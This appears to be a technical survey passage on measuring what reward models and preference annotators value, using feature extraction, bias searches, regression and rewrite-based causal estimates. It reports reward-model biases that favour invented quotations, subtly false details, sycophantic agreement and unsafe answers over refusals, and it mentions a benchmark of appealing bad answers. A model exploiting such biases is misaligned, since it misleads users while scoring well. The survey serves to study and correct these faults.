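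The features often matched the reasons annotators gave for their choices. Part of Community Alignment includes short written explanations, which the method did not use. The researchers took 5,000 pairs and had a language model judge whether the explanation matched any of the pair's four active features. It did in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The rate for inactive features shows that the judging was lenient, but the gap is still large. People also describe their own reasons poorly, so a perfect match was unlikely.

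### Different annotators, different preferences

The table gives some of the features that the method found. Changes in win rate are in percentage points.

| Dataset | The response... | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the user's request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
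| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | asserts definite opinions | −8 | 23% |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | uses slang or informal language | +7 | 10% |

HH-RLHF's annotators preferred responses that refused harmful requests, while LMArena's users voted heavily against refusals. Movva and colleagues read the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and found that the refusals were usually appropriate and the winning answer was often unsafe.

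A separate autoencoder produced each dataset's features, so two features with similar names may not be the same thing. For a fairer comparison, the researchers picked 12 relatively general features and had a language model look for them in 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely on HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on LMArena and hurt on PRISM. A developer who pools such datasets to train one reward model may get a model whose value for jokes doesn't match any of the groups' preferences.

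Annotators within a dataset also disagree. Community Alignment's annotators generally preferred lists to paragraphs, but the researchers estimate that 18% tended to prefer paragraphs.

These results don't show that a feature caused anyone's choice, and Movva and colleagues don't claim that they do. For example, hostility to environmental causes is unlikely to explain the 34-point penalty for sustainability, because three-quarters of Community Alignment's annotators placed themselves at the political centre or on the left. In the examples that the researchers read, the responses brought up sustainability when it had little to do with the prompt, so the annotators may have been punishing irrelevance. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability itself, even in answers to people who had asked about it, because it is trained to use anything that predicts the choice.

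In one case they did test what a reward model learns. They trained one on LMArena's data and evaluated it on the safety questions of the RewardBench 2 benchmark. It got 8.9% right, where guessing would get 25%. They then took the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature, swapped the preferred and rejected responses, and trained again. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other skills. This shows that the choices in those pairs strongly affected how the reward model scored unsafe answers, though not why visitors disliked those refusals.

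### Having a language model propose the attributes

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method for the same kind of data. The method shows a language model one pair at a time, along with the annotator's choice, and asks for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". After near-duplicates are merged, a model judges which response each principle favors in every pair, and the method keeps the principles that match the annotators' choices more often than not. A language model given the resulting list should then be able to reproduce choices it hasn't seen. In one test, the researchers reversed every label in a set of human comparisons, so that the rejected answer was always marked as preferred. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without a list and 66% with a list extracted from 65 pairs.

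The researchers call their lists a "lossy", non-unique summary of the data, so a different list might have done as well. By default they also discard principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, so the lists can miss rare but serious preferences. Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking the top ten features from each. Of their own 50 features, 43 significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. They developed one of the two methods, so their comparison deserves some caution. No principle captured the preference for unsafe answers in LMArena's data, or even the preference for headings and bold type. The 10% cutoff is unlikely to be the main reason, because refusals occurred in 16% of LMArena's pairs and heavy formatting in 45%. The language model tended to propose broad virtues, such as addressing the request "with creativity and clarity",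 and was therefore unlikely to include a preference that nobody would defend.

Both methods explain human choices. To find out what a particular reward model values, researchers can have a language model propose attributes and then test each one on the reward model's own scores.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, searched for biases in Skywork-V2-8B, an open-weight reward model that led RewardBench 2 at the time. They defined a bias as an attribute that raises the reward model's score but makes a response less likely to win when Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as judge. Their search therefore excludes attributes that both models favour, however strongly those attributes affect the score.

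Wang and colleagues wrote 20 topics, from Python debugging to requests for agreement with a conspiracy theory, and had language models generate prompts for each. Six smaller language models answered the prompts. Another language model read groups of answers with their scores and proposed attributes that were more common among the high-scoring ones. The researchers didn't mention reward model biases in that model's instructions, because it might have fallen back on well-known examples.

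To test a candidate attribute, GPT-5-mini rewrites a set of responses to include it and changes as little else as it can. The reward model scores the original and the rewrite, and the judge compares them. The search keeps the candidates that best combine a higher score from the reward model with an unfavorable verdict from the judge. A language model then writes variations on them, and the cycle repeats. The candidates left after the last round are tested again on new prompts, with rewrites by models from three companies. Using several rewriters matters because the score changes that any two of them produced for the same response had a correlation of only about 0.5.

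The strangest result was a bias towards triple spaces between words, which appeared when users asked for opinions on political events and figures. It took four rounds to find:

| Round | Attribute | Average change in score | How often the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 2 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 3 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
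| 4 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The line of attributes began with a typo in one of the sampled responses. The reward model penalised typos and doubled words, but both candidate attributes survived, presumably because the judge disliked them so much. Each round used a small new batch of prompts, so the difference between the last two rows may be noise. None of the original responses contained triple spaces, so no analysis of them could have revealed the bias.

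The search ended with 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. On a fresh set of prompts, ten of them had statistically significant effects in the expected direction on both the reward model and the judge. When users asked about events that had never happened, the reward model scored responses higher if they included an invented quotation from a named official. Wang and colleagues suspected that this was a special case, so they wrote a broader attribute themselves, covering any specific, subtly false details about the event. Adding such details raised the score by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the result only 16% of the time. An attribute that survives the search may therefore describe only one instance of what the reward model favors.

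Whether an item on the list is a fault depends partly on who is judging. One of the ten is a suggestion that a user distressed about a conspiracy theory speak to a mental health professional, and many people would agree with how the reward model scores it.

The researchers searched topic by topic because what a reward model values can depend on the prompt. In a preliminary test with the same rewriting method, turning text into a list changed Skywork's score by an average of 0.02 across a broad mixture of prompts, indistinguishable from zero. On requests for how-to guides, it raised the score by 2.30. If the researchers had searched only the broad mixture, they could easily have concluded that lists don't matter.

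### What the search misses

The search found no biases on 13 of the 20 topics, which could mean that the reward model had none there or that the search missed them. To test the search, Wang and colleagues planted biases by adding a fixed bonus to a reward model's scores whenever a response opened with a word like "Certainly", contained section headers or contained a list. They also added random noise to stand in for the effects of everything else. Then they checked whether the first round of proposals included the planted attribute.

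Noise made little difference. Even when it was large compared with the bonus, the language model often proposed the right attribute, so it can't have been relying only on the scores. It may have partly guessed, since headers, lists and cheerful openings are among the best-known quirks of chatbots. A subtler planted bias would have made a harder test. How common the attribute was did matter, and the language model found it most often when many responses had it and many lacked it. These results rest on ten trials per setting and cover only the first round of proposals.

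An attribute that no sampled response contains is unlikely to come up in the first round, but a later variation can still reach it, as happened with the triple spaces. To test whether the extra rounds helped, Wang and colleagues compared three searches that each considered 320 candidates. One ran for five rounds with four variations on each survivor, one ran for three rounds with eight variations, and one tested all its candidates in a single round. The searches found biases on only six topics, and on those the five-round search did best overall and the single-round search did worst. But they ran each search only once and accept that firm conclusions would need more runs.

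### Explanations that fail their own test

A language model can also try to explain why a reward model scored one response higher than another, by naming an attribute that might account for the gap. Such explanations are easy to produce and often sound convincing, so *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests them with two edits. A language model adds the proposed attribute to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes the attribute from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its score.

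They used the same test to train a better explainer. First they fine-tuned a small language model to imitate GPT-4o's explanations. They had it propose several attributes for each of about 4,000 pairs and tested every proposal. Then they used direct preference optimization to train it to favour explanations like those that had passed both halves of the test over ones like those that hadn't. The table gives the share of explanations that passed both halves on new pairs, with Qwen3-4B as the small model. The fixed-list column shows results for an earlier method that edits responses to change attributes from a prewritten list, with GPT-4o choosing three attributes for each pair.

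| Reward model | Fixed list | GPT-4o | Explainer before feedback | Explainer after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21.1% | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Skywork-V2 (1.7B) | 23.1% | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2% | 38.1% | 38.0% | 42.9% |

Feedback from the reward model helped. With it, adding the attribute raised the FsfairX score 65.3% of the time, up from 45.0%, and removing the attribute lowered the score 58.6% of the time, up from 42.5%. The fixed list did worst everywhere, another sign that a written list can miss a lot.

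Yet even the best combination of explainer and reward model passed only 48.4% of the time. The test is also lenient, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. If edits moved the score up or down at random, an explanation would pass both halves 25% of the time. The fixed list did worse than that, and its success rate was under 30% in each half separately, which suggests that cases where no suitable edit was possible counted as failures. Some of the gain from training may therefore come from choosing attributes that are easy to edit, which aren't necessarily the ones that affect the score most.

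An explanation can describe how the preferred response differs even if it fails to predict how the score changes. He and colleagues also gave each explanation to a language model and asked which of the two responses fitted it better. For the best explainer, the language model picked the higher-scoring response 91.6% of the time. So nearly all its explanations named something that distinguished the preferred response, but changing that attribute moved the score as predicted in both directions less than half the time. An analyst who checked only whether explanations matched the reward model's choices would be far too confident in them.

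A failure may also mean that the attribute affects the score by different amounts in different responses. For a prompt about why waves are always on land, the proposed attribute was asking the user to specify the kind of wave. Adding it to the poor answer raised the score by 2.47, but removing it from the good answer lowered the score by only 0.31. This explanation passed, but the effect in the good answer was small enough that it could easily have disappeared or changed sign.

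Passing the test isn't conclusive either. The lower-scoring response to a question about why cattle can fly included the confusing claim that cattle have wings but can't naturally fly. The proposed attribute was answering directly before giving context, so the editor added "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start, and the score rose by 2.73. The edit made the response both more direct and more accurate, and either change may have raised the score.

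In another example, the attribute looks more clearly separate from quality. The prompt was to solve $2v - 24 + 26 = 0$, which gives $v = -1$. Both responses were wrong. One gave 4 with no working, and the other went through several steps and arrived at 24. RM-Mistral-7B scored the second higher, and the explanation was that it showed its steps. Adding steps to the short answer raised its score by 1.31, and removing them from the long one lowered its score by 3.59.

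He and colleagues also used the explainer to look for recurring faults. They took pairs where RM-Mistral-7B disagreed with human annotators, kept the explanations that had passed both halves of the test, and grouped them into six patterns. These included padding, prestigious-sounding language, repeating the user's details back to them, and adding precise figures for uncertainty. They then added these patterns to responses that people had rejected and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better response. Its accuracy on RewardHackBench, a benchmark of superficially appealing bad answers, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the six patterns accounted for about 2.5 points of the improvement and extra training of any kind accounted for the rest.

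## Estimating values from existing responses

Once an analyst has a list of attributes, the easiest way to estimate their values is to use existing responses, since nobody has to write or edit any text. The analyst records which attributes each response has, collects the reward model's scores, and runs a hedonic regression of the scores on the attributes. However, attributes in existing responses often occur together, and a regression can only separate the effects of attributes that sometimes occur apart.

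### A worked example

Suppose a language model has written 100 answers to a single prompt and a reward model has scored them. The table gives the average score for each kind of answer, with the number of answers in brackets.

| | No list | List |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0 (40) | 1.6 (10) |
| Long | 1.2 (10) | 1.8 (40) |

The long answers have an average score of

$$\frac{10 \times 1.2 + 40 \times 1.8}{50} = 1.68,$$

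and the short ones have an average of 1.12, so the raw comparison values length at 0.56. But 80% of the long answers contain a list, compared with 20% of the short ones, so part of that gap comes from lists. Among answers without a list, the long ones score 0.2 higher. Among answers with a list, they also score 0.2 higher. A regression on both attributes combines these two comparisons and gives

$$\text{score} = 1.0 + 0.2 \times \text{long} + 0.6 \times \text{list}.$$

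The value of a list relative to length also depends on the method. In the regression, a list is worth three times as much as the step from short to long, but in the raw comparisons it is worth only 1.3 times as much (0.72 for lists and 0.56 for length).

The long answers in this collection score 0.56 higher than the short ones, and that figure helps predict which answers best-of-N sampling will pick. The regression's 0.2, unlike the 0.56, predicts how much the score would change if someone lengthened a short answer without adding a list, provided that long and short answers don't differ in some other way that affects the score.

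### Running the regression on many prompts

Most datasets have many prompts with a few responses each. Because each prompt's scores have an arbitrary overall level, the regression needs a separate intercept $a_x$ for every prompt $x$:

$$r(x,y) = a_x + \beta_1 z_1(y) + \dots + \beta_K z_K(y) + e.$$

Here $z_k$ records attribute $k$, $\beta_k$ is its implicit value, and $e$ is the part of the score that the attributes don't explain. The regression in effect compares each response with the average response to the same prompt, so a prompt whose responses are all long contributes nothing to the estimated value of length. With two responses per prompt, the regression predicts the gap between their scores from the differences in their attributes.

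If the data contain choices instead of scores, the attribute differences $\Delta z_k$ go into a logistic regression:

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma\big(\beta_1 \Delta z_1 + \dots + \beta_K \Delta z_K\big).$$

These coefficients describe whoever made the choices, not a reward model that learned from them.

Code can count words and headings exactly, but labelling attributes such as flattery or formality takes a reader, usually a language model. Language models make mistakes even on simple attributes. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) asked three models whether surface features, such as a keyword or more than two commas, were present in pairs of sentences. The models' answers agreed with a program's 94%, 86% and 79% of the time.

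Such mistakes can bias the results even if they are random. If the labeller got one in ten of the list labels wrong in the worked example, the regression would give 0.40 for lists and 0.37 for length. Of the long answers marked as having no list, 31% would actually have one, compared with 3% of the short answers marked that way, so the regression would attribute some of the effect of lists to length.

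The regression also assumes that the values add up, which the analyst can check by including the product of two attributes. In the example, a list adds 0.6 to the score of both short and long answers. If the long answers with lists averaged 2.2 instead of 1.8, a list would add 0.6 to a short answer and 1.0 to a long one. The product of an attribute and the prompt type can matter even more, as Skywork's very different values for lists on different prompts suggest. For length, it's safer to use several length bands or add a squared term, because extra words may raise the score only up to a point.

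When calculating the uncertainty, the analyst should treat prompts as the independent observations, not responses. Suppose the value of a list varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the dataset has 100 prompts. The estimated average then has a standard error of at least

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.05,$$

whether each prompt has two responses or two thousand. Ordinary standard errors ignore this and keep shrinking as responses accumulate. One remedy is to draw prompts at random with replacement, keep all the responses to each prompt drawn, and run the regression again. Repeating this a thousand times shows how much the estimates vary.

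### When an attribute is missing

Now suppose nobody recorded which answers contained lists. Let $L$ be 1 for long answers and $K$ be 1 for answers with a list, and suppose the true relationship is

$$r = a + \beta_L L + \beta_K K + e,$$

where $e$ averages zero for every kind of answer. The average scores of long and short answers are then

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{long}] = a + \beta_L + \beta_K\,P(\text{list} \mid \text{long}),$$

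$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{short}] = a + \beta_K\,P(\text{list} \mid \text{short}).$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives the value that a regression on length alone would report:

$$\beta_L + \beta_K\big[P(\text{list} \mid \text{long}) - P(\text{list} \mid \text{short})\big].$$

The second term is the bias from the missing attribute. In the example it is $0.6 \times (0.8 - 0.2) = 0.36$, and adding the true value of 0.2 gives 0.56, which matches the raw comparison.

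A missing attribute causes bias only if it affects the score and also occurs more often in one group than in the other. Collecting more responses of the same kind narrows the confidence interval around the biased estimate without reducing the bias. When the regression includes other controls, the bias depends roughly on how much the missing attribute still differs between long and short responses that match on those controls.

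The bias can also hide an effect. If the reward model subtracted 0.36 for length instead of adding 0.2, the raw comparison would be zero, and an analyst might conclude that length didn't matter.

Missing attributes are a particular concern with reward models. Unlike a person, whose mood and attention vary, a reward model normally gives the same response the same score every time. So $e$ consists of the effects of attributes the analyst left out, along with any interactions and curvature. Correctness is often one of those attributes, because it takes a lot of work to check. If longer answers are right more often, the estimated value of length will include part of the value of correctness.

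Adding every available control isn't a solution either, because each control changes the question. Once the regression controls for the number of facts in a response, the value of length becomes the value of extra words that add no facts. That may be exactly what an analyst who is worried about padding wants to know, but it isn't the value of a longer answer as most people would understand it. (A reward model's own training data can also lack attributes that influenced people's choices, which is a separate problem.)

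### When two attributes never occur apart

Suppose the table instead had 50 short answers with no list, 50 long answers with a list, and none of the other two kinds. The two averages are 1.0 and 1.8, so length and a list are worth 0.8 together. The values could be 0.2 for length and 0.6 for a list, or 0.8 and 0, or −0.5 and 1.3. All of these fit the data perfectly, and a million more answers of the same two kinds wouldn't help to choose between them.

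Statisticians call this a failure of overlap. To estimate the value of length with other attributes held fixed, the analyst needs some long and some short responses at every combination of those attributes:

$$0 < P(\text{long} \mid \text{other attributes}) < 1.$$

Software may still return an estimate. Some programs drop one of the two attributes and assign the full 0.8 to the other. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, assigns 0.4 to each. In both cases the split comes from the method, not the data.

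There can also be some overlap but too little to give a useful estimate. If scores within each kind of answer have a standard deviation of 0.32, the value of length has a standard error of 0.064 with 25 answers of each kind and 0.08 with the original 40, 10, 10 and 40. With 49, 1, 1 and 49, the standard error is 0.23, which is larger than the value itself, because the estimate depends almost entirely on two answers that are each the only one of their kind.

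The first version of RewardBench had this problem. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that in RewardBench's maths questions, the preferred responses put the final answer in a box, while the rejected ones put it after the heading "# Answer". No regression on these pairs could separate the value of a correct answer from that of a box. A reward model that had learned only to prefer boxes would have ranked the pairs correctly.

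Analysts can also create this failure themselves by adding the response's embedding to the regression. They might do this to control for the whole response, since nobody can name every attribute. But if the embedding is detailed enough to reveal whether a response contains a list, then responses with the same embedding either all have a list or all lack one. The analyst then can't compare otherwise similar responses with and without a list, as in the 50, 0, 0 and 50 example.

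Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, avoid this problem by keeping only the information in the text that helps predict the outcome. They first train a language model to predict the outcome for each text $X$ with the attribute, $Q_1(X)$, and without it, $Q_0(X)$. A second model uses only those two predictions to estimate the probability that the text has the attribute. A standard formula then combines the predictions and probabilities into an estimate of the effect, averaged over the texts that have the attribute.

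Details that only reveal the attribute are excluded, because they don't help predict the outcome within either group. Overlap can still fail if details that affect the outcome also reveal the attribute. Analysts can check for this by seeing whether the estimated probabilities of having the attribute are close to 0 or 1.

To test the method, Gui and Veitch took 10,685 Amazon reviews of music and simulated an outcome, setting the true effect of a review being positive to either 0 or 1. They compared their method with a simpler one that averages $Q_1(X) - Q_0(X)$ over the positive reviews. Across eight settings, the simpler method's average bias ranged from 0.08 to 0.56, and its 95% confidence intervals almost never contained the true effect. The new method's bias ranged from 0.002 to 0.11. Its intervals contained the true effect 57% to 87% of the time, so they somewhat understate the uncertainty.

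They also applied the method to real complaints about financial companies. In the raw comparison, polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely to get a response within 15 days. After adjusting for the text, the method estimated that politeness made a response within that time 20 points more likely. Nobody knows the true effect, so the adjusted estimate could be wrong too, but adjustment clearly changed the result a lot.

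### How wrong could the estimate be?

Some attributes will always be missing, and *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) derives a limit on how much they could change the result. The paper defines the isolated effect of an attribute as its average effect when the rest of the text has the same distribution with and without the attribute. The natural effect also includes the effect of whatever usually accompanies the attribute. In the worked example, the isolated effect of length is 0.2 and the natural effect is 0.56.

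An estimate that leaves out part of the text can differ from the isolated effect by at most

$$\sigma\,\nu\,C_Y\,C_D.$$

The analyst can estimate the first two quantities from the data:

- $\sigma$ is the typical error (the root mean square) when predicting the score from the attributes in the analysis.
- $\nu$ is the typical size of the weights that make the two groups comparable. A long response gets a weight of one divided by its probability of being long, given the controls, and a short response gets minus one divided by its probability of being short. Poor overlap makes some of these weights enormous.

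The other two, $C_Y^2$ and $C_D^2$, describe the missing attribute, so the analyst has to choose their values. $C_Y^2$ is the share of the unexplained variation in scores that the missing attribute would account for. $C_D^2$ is the proportion by which controlling for the missing attribute would increase the average squared weight.

In the example with lists unrecorded, half the answers are long, so every weight is 2 or −2 and $\nu = 2$. With a standard deviation of 0.32 within each kind of answer, $\sigma$ is 0.4. Lists would account for 36% of the unexplained variation, so $C_Y = 0.6$. Controlling for them would raise the average squared weight from 4 to 6.25, an increase of 56.25%, so $C_D = 0.75$. The limit is therefore

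$$0.4 \times 2 \times 0.6 \times 0.75 = 0.36,$$

which here equals the actual bias. An analyst who had guessed $C_Y$ and $C_D$ correctly would have concluded that the true value was between 0.20 and 0.92.

One way to choose plausible values is to leave out a recorded attribute, such as bold type, and calculate its $C_Y$ and $C_D$. The analyst can then consider whether any unrecorded attribute is likely to matter more than bold type.

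Lin and colleagues also suggest reporting a robustness value, which is the size of the estimate divided by $\sigma\nu$. In the example it is $0.56/0.8 = 0.7$. The estimate has the right sign as long as $C_Y C_D$ is below 0.7. For lists the product is 0.45, so the sign is right, although the estimate is nearly three times the true value.

Lin and colleagues report that in tests where they knew the true effect, the robustness value corresponded closely to how well an estimate recovered it. But that isn't guaranteed. If the analyst controls for lists, the estimate becomes exactly right, yet its robustness value falls to

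$$\frac{0.2}{0.32 \times 2.5} = 0.25.$$

A smaller estimate is easier to overturn, and controlling for lists makes the weights more extreme. Richer controls generally reduce $\sigma$ and increase $\nu$. With counts of 49, 1, 1 and 49, $\nu$ would be 7.1 and the robustness value would be only 0.09. A very large $\nu$ is a warning that the controls almost determine the attribute.

### Regressions on people's choices

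*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), an influential early study, used a regression to investigate whether human preference data encourage sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each of 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 attributes, such as truthfulness and empathy. A Bayesian logistic regression then used these comparisons to predict the human annotators' choices, rather than a model's scores, with a prior that pulled the coefficients towards zero.

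The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, and a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data predicted about 72%. GPT-4's labels thus came closer to a reward model's accuracy on HH-RLHF than Movva and colleagues' features did, perhaps because GPT-4 could judge which response was more truthful.

No single attribute changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive attributes, though its rank depended on the settings. The annotators also favoured truthful responses.

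Sharma and colleagues asked GPT-4 separately about views the user stated and views the user only implied. The two coefficients had a correlation of −0.3 in the regression's posterior, the strongest of any pair, so when one was higher the other tended to be lower. This is a mild form of the overlap problem, in which the data determine the sum of two values better than each value separately. Sharma and colleagues reported only the combined effect, so they didn't have to justify separate estimates.

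A single coefficient for agreement may still combine preferences for warranted and unwarranted agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines HH-RLHF, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena (later LMArena) with a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the gap varied between datasets. The largest gaps often occurred where agreement was appropriate, so some of the apparent preference for agreement is probably a preference for agreement when the user is right.

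A preference in the data does not translate simply into a model's behaviour. When Sharma and colleagues optimised responses against the preference model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

LMArena ranks chatbots with a regression on choices, a Bradley-Terry model that estimates each chatbot's strength from visitors' votes. An option called style control adds the two answers' differences in length and formatting to the regression, so that a chatbot doesn't rise in the rankings just because visitors like its style. The regression needs both the strengths and the style terms because, by the omitted-attribute formula, a chatbot's strength would include the value of its style if the style terms were left out, and the value of style would include the quality of whichever chatbots use it most if the strengths were left out. But style control may also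 remove credit that a chatbot deserves, if its answers are longer because they are more complete.

A more recent study of HH-RLHF shows the difference between predicting choices and valuing attributes. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten models to predict which response the annotators chose, first from the text alone and then from the text plus four features. The table shows the best model's AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

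| Input | AUC |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.74 |
| Text and refusal indicator | 0.76 |
| Text and length | 0.77 |
| Text and similarity to the prompt | 0.79 |
| Text and toxicity score | 0.80 |
| Text and all four features | 0.84 |

Yet the features hardly differed between chosen and rejected responses. Chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and the refusal rates were almost identical. Oprea and Bâra attribute the improvement to combinations of individually weak features, which is possible because a raw difference near zero can conceal a real effect. But they report no confidence intervals for these improvements, and the text already contains all the information in the four features. Some of the gain may reflect a weak starting point, since Movva and colleagues' reward model reached 0.789 on HH-RLHF from text alone, although on a different selection of pairs.

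The refusal indicator is also doubtful because it classed 72–73% of responses as refusals, which seems far too high for a dataset with so many ordinary requests. Even if the indicator were accurate, an increase in AUC would measure how much a feature helps with prediction, not its implicit value or even whether people like it.

### Benchmark labels and reward scores

Ravuru and Srivastava looked for superficial patterns in RewardBench 2. They had GPT-4o read examples without their labels and propose patterns as short pieces of code. They tested whether each pattern was associated with the benchmark's chosen or rejected responses, and kept those whose association also appeared in separate data. The odds ratio in the table is the odds of the listed outcome for responses with the pattern, divided by the odds for responses without it.

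| Part of the benchmark | Pattern | Associated with being | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | more than 300 words | rejected | 6.4 |
| Focus | more than three bullet points | rejected | 6.1 |
| Safety | apologetic language | chosen | 25.5 |
| Maths | "let me help you solve this step by step" | chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | section headings | chosen | 2.8 |
| Ties | much longer than the prompt | rejected | 2.0 |

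On precise instruction following, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed.

The test covers one pattern at a time, so the odds ratios don't adjust for the other patterns. Long responses probably contain more bullet points, so the first two rows may largely describe the same responses. Some associations are also unsurprising. For example, apologetic language often accompanies a refusal, which is often the right answer to an unsafe request.

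Ravuru and Srivastava describe these patterns as known reward-model biases, but this analysis did not use a reward model. The results explain the benchmark's labels. In the Focus section, for example, the labels favour shorter responses, so a reward model that favoured length would tend to do badly there. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2024) studies reward models and reports a correlation between length and reward. As in the worked example, such a correlation can include the value of anything else that long responses tend to contain.

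In another part of their study, Ravuru and Srivastava checked whether models relied on the patterns in their training data. They found ten patterns associated with the labels in MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They then edited the patterns out of the sentences and recorded how this changed the predictions of two language models trained on MNLI. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, had no statistically significant effect on either model, but that test used only 27 examples and could easily have missed an effect.

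## Measuring values by editing responses

A regression can only compare existing responses. An analyst with access to the reward model can create new comparisons by editing many responses to change one attribute, scoring both versions of each, and averaging the score differences. In the example where every long answer had a list and no short answer did, the analyst could remove the lists from the long answers and score them again.

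Code can make some edits exactly, such as putting a response's key terms in bold without changing anything else. But it can't make a response more positive or more complex, so for most attributes a language model has to make the edit, and it usually changes other things too.

### Which responses to edit

The average causal effect, the score change from switching one attribute alone, is an average over all responses. The analyst can also take the average over only the responses that already have the attribute, or only those that lack it:

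$$\tau_{\text{with}} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_{\text{with}})-r(x,y_{\text{without}}) \mid \text{original has the attribute}\big],$$

$$\tau_{\text{without}} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_{\text{with}})-r(x,y_{\text{without}}) \mid \text{original lacks it}\big].$$

Statisticians call these the average effects on the treated and on the untreated. If a share $p$ of the responses have the attribute, the average causal effect is $p\,\tau_{\text{with}} + (1-p)\,\tau_{\text{without}}$.

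Suppose a collection has 50 how-to guides and 50 letters of condolence, and a list adds 1.0 to a guide's score but takes 0.5 off a letter's. Forty of the guides and ten of the letters contain lists. Then

$$\tau_{\text{with}} = \frac{40(1.0)+10(-0.5)}{50} = 0.7, \qquad \tau_{\text{without}} = \frac{10(1.0)+40(-0.5)}{50} = -0.2,$$

and the average causal effect is 0.25. The averages differ because lists mostly appear where the reward model gives credit for them. If a list were worth the same everywhere, all three would be equal.

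Which average to use depends on the question. The 0.7 measures how much the existing lists contribute to the scores, while the −0.2 is the figure to use for predicting what would happen if a language model began adding lists to responses that lack them. Reber and colleagues found that the averages can differ substantially on real reward models.

### Why a single rewrite misleads

Suppose the rewriter also corrects spelling and tidies the layout, and that this raises a response's score by $e$. If the rewriter removes the attribute, the analyst subtracts the rewrite's score from the original's, so the estimate is the true effect minus $e$. If the rewriter adds the attribute, the analyst subtracts the original's score from the rewrite's, so the estimate is the true effect plus $e$.

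The two errors cancel in the overall average if the groups are equally large and the rewriter improves both equally, but not if one group was originally messier. In Reber and colleagues' film reviews, only the reviews that began with a vowel contained misspellings, so GPT-4o's corrections made beginning with a vowel appear to lower the score.

Their method, RATE (short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), has the language model rewrite each response twice. The first rewrite switches the attribute and the second switches it back. The analyst then compares the two rewrites with each other and never uses the original's score. Write $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ for a rewrite of $y$ that has the attribute and $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ for one that lacks it. With $n_1$ responses that have the attribute and $n_0$ that lack it, the estimates are

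$$\hat\tau_{\text{with}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{\text{has it}}\Big[r\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big)-r\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)\Big],$$

$$\hat\tau_{\text{without}} = \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{\text{lacks it}}\Big[r\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big)-r\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big)\Big].$$

Weighting these by the two groups' shares gives the estimate of the average causal effect. Here are the scores for two of the film reviews, where the attribute is beginning with a vowel:

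| | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite | Single-rewrite estimate | RATE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with a vowel, misspelled | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Begins with a consonant, spelled correctly | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

In the first row, both rewrites are free of spelling mistakes, so the correction no longer affects the comparison.

Less artificial examples show the same pattern. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a set of questions and answers from an online forum, which GPT-4o made longer or shorter and then changed back. One began as a cramped, unpunctuated list of the advantages of solid-state drives. The longer version also had a cleaner layout, and its score from a reward model called ArmoRM rose from 0.134 to 0.174. When GPT-4o shortened that version, the clean layout remained and the score was 0.163. The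 single-rewrite estimate of the effect of the extra length is 0.040, and the RATE estimate is 0.010. Averaged over all eight answers, the estimates are 0.019 and 0.002. Eight answers are far too few to measure how much a reward model values length, but they show how much of an apparent effect can come from tidying.

The second rewrite also adds random variation, so RATE needs a fairly large sample. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost only about $60.

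### When the errors don't cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. They divide a response's features into the target attribute $W$, features $Z$ that the rewriter never changes (such as the topic), and features $\xi$ that it might change by accident (such as spelling).

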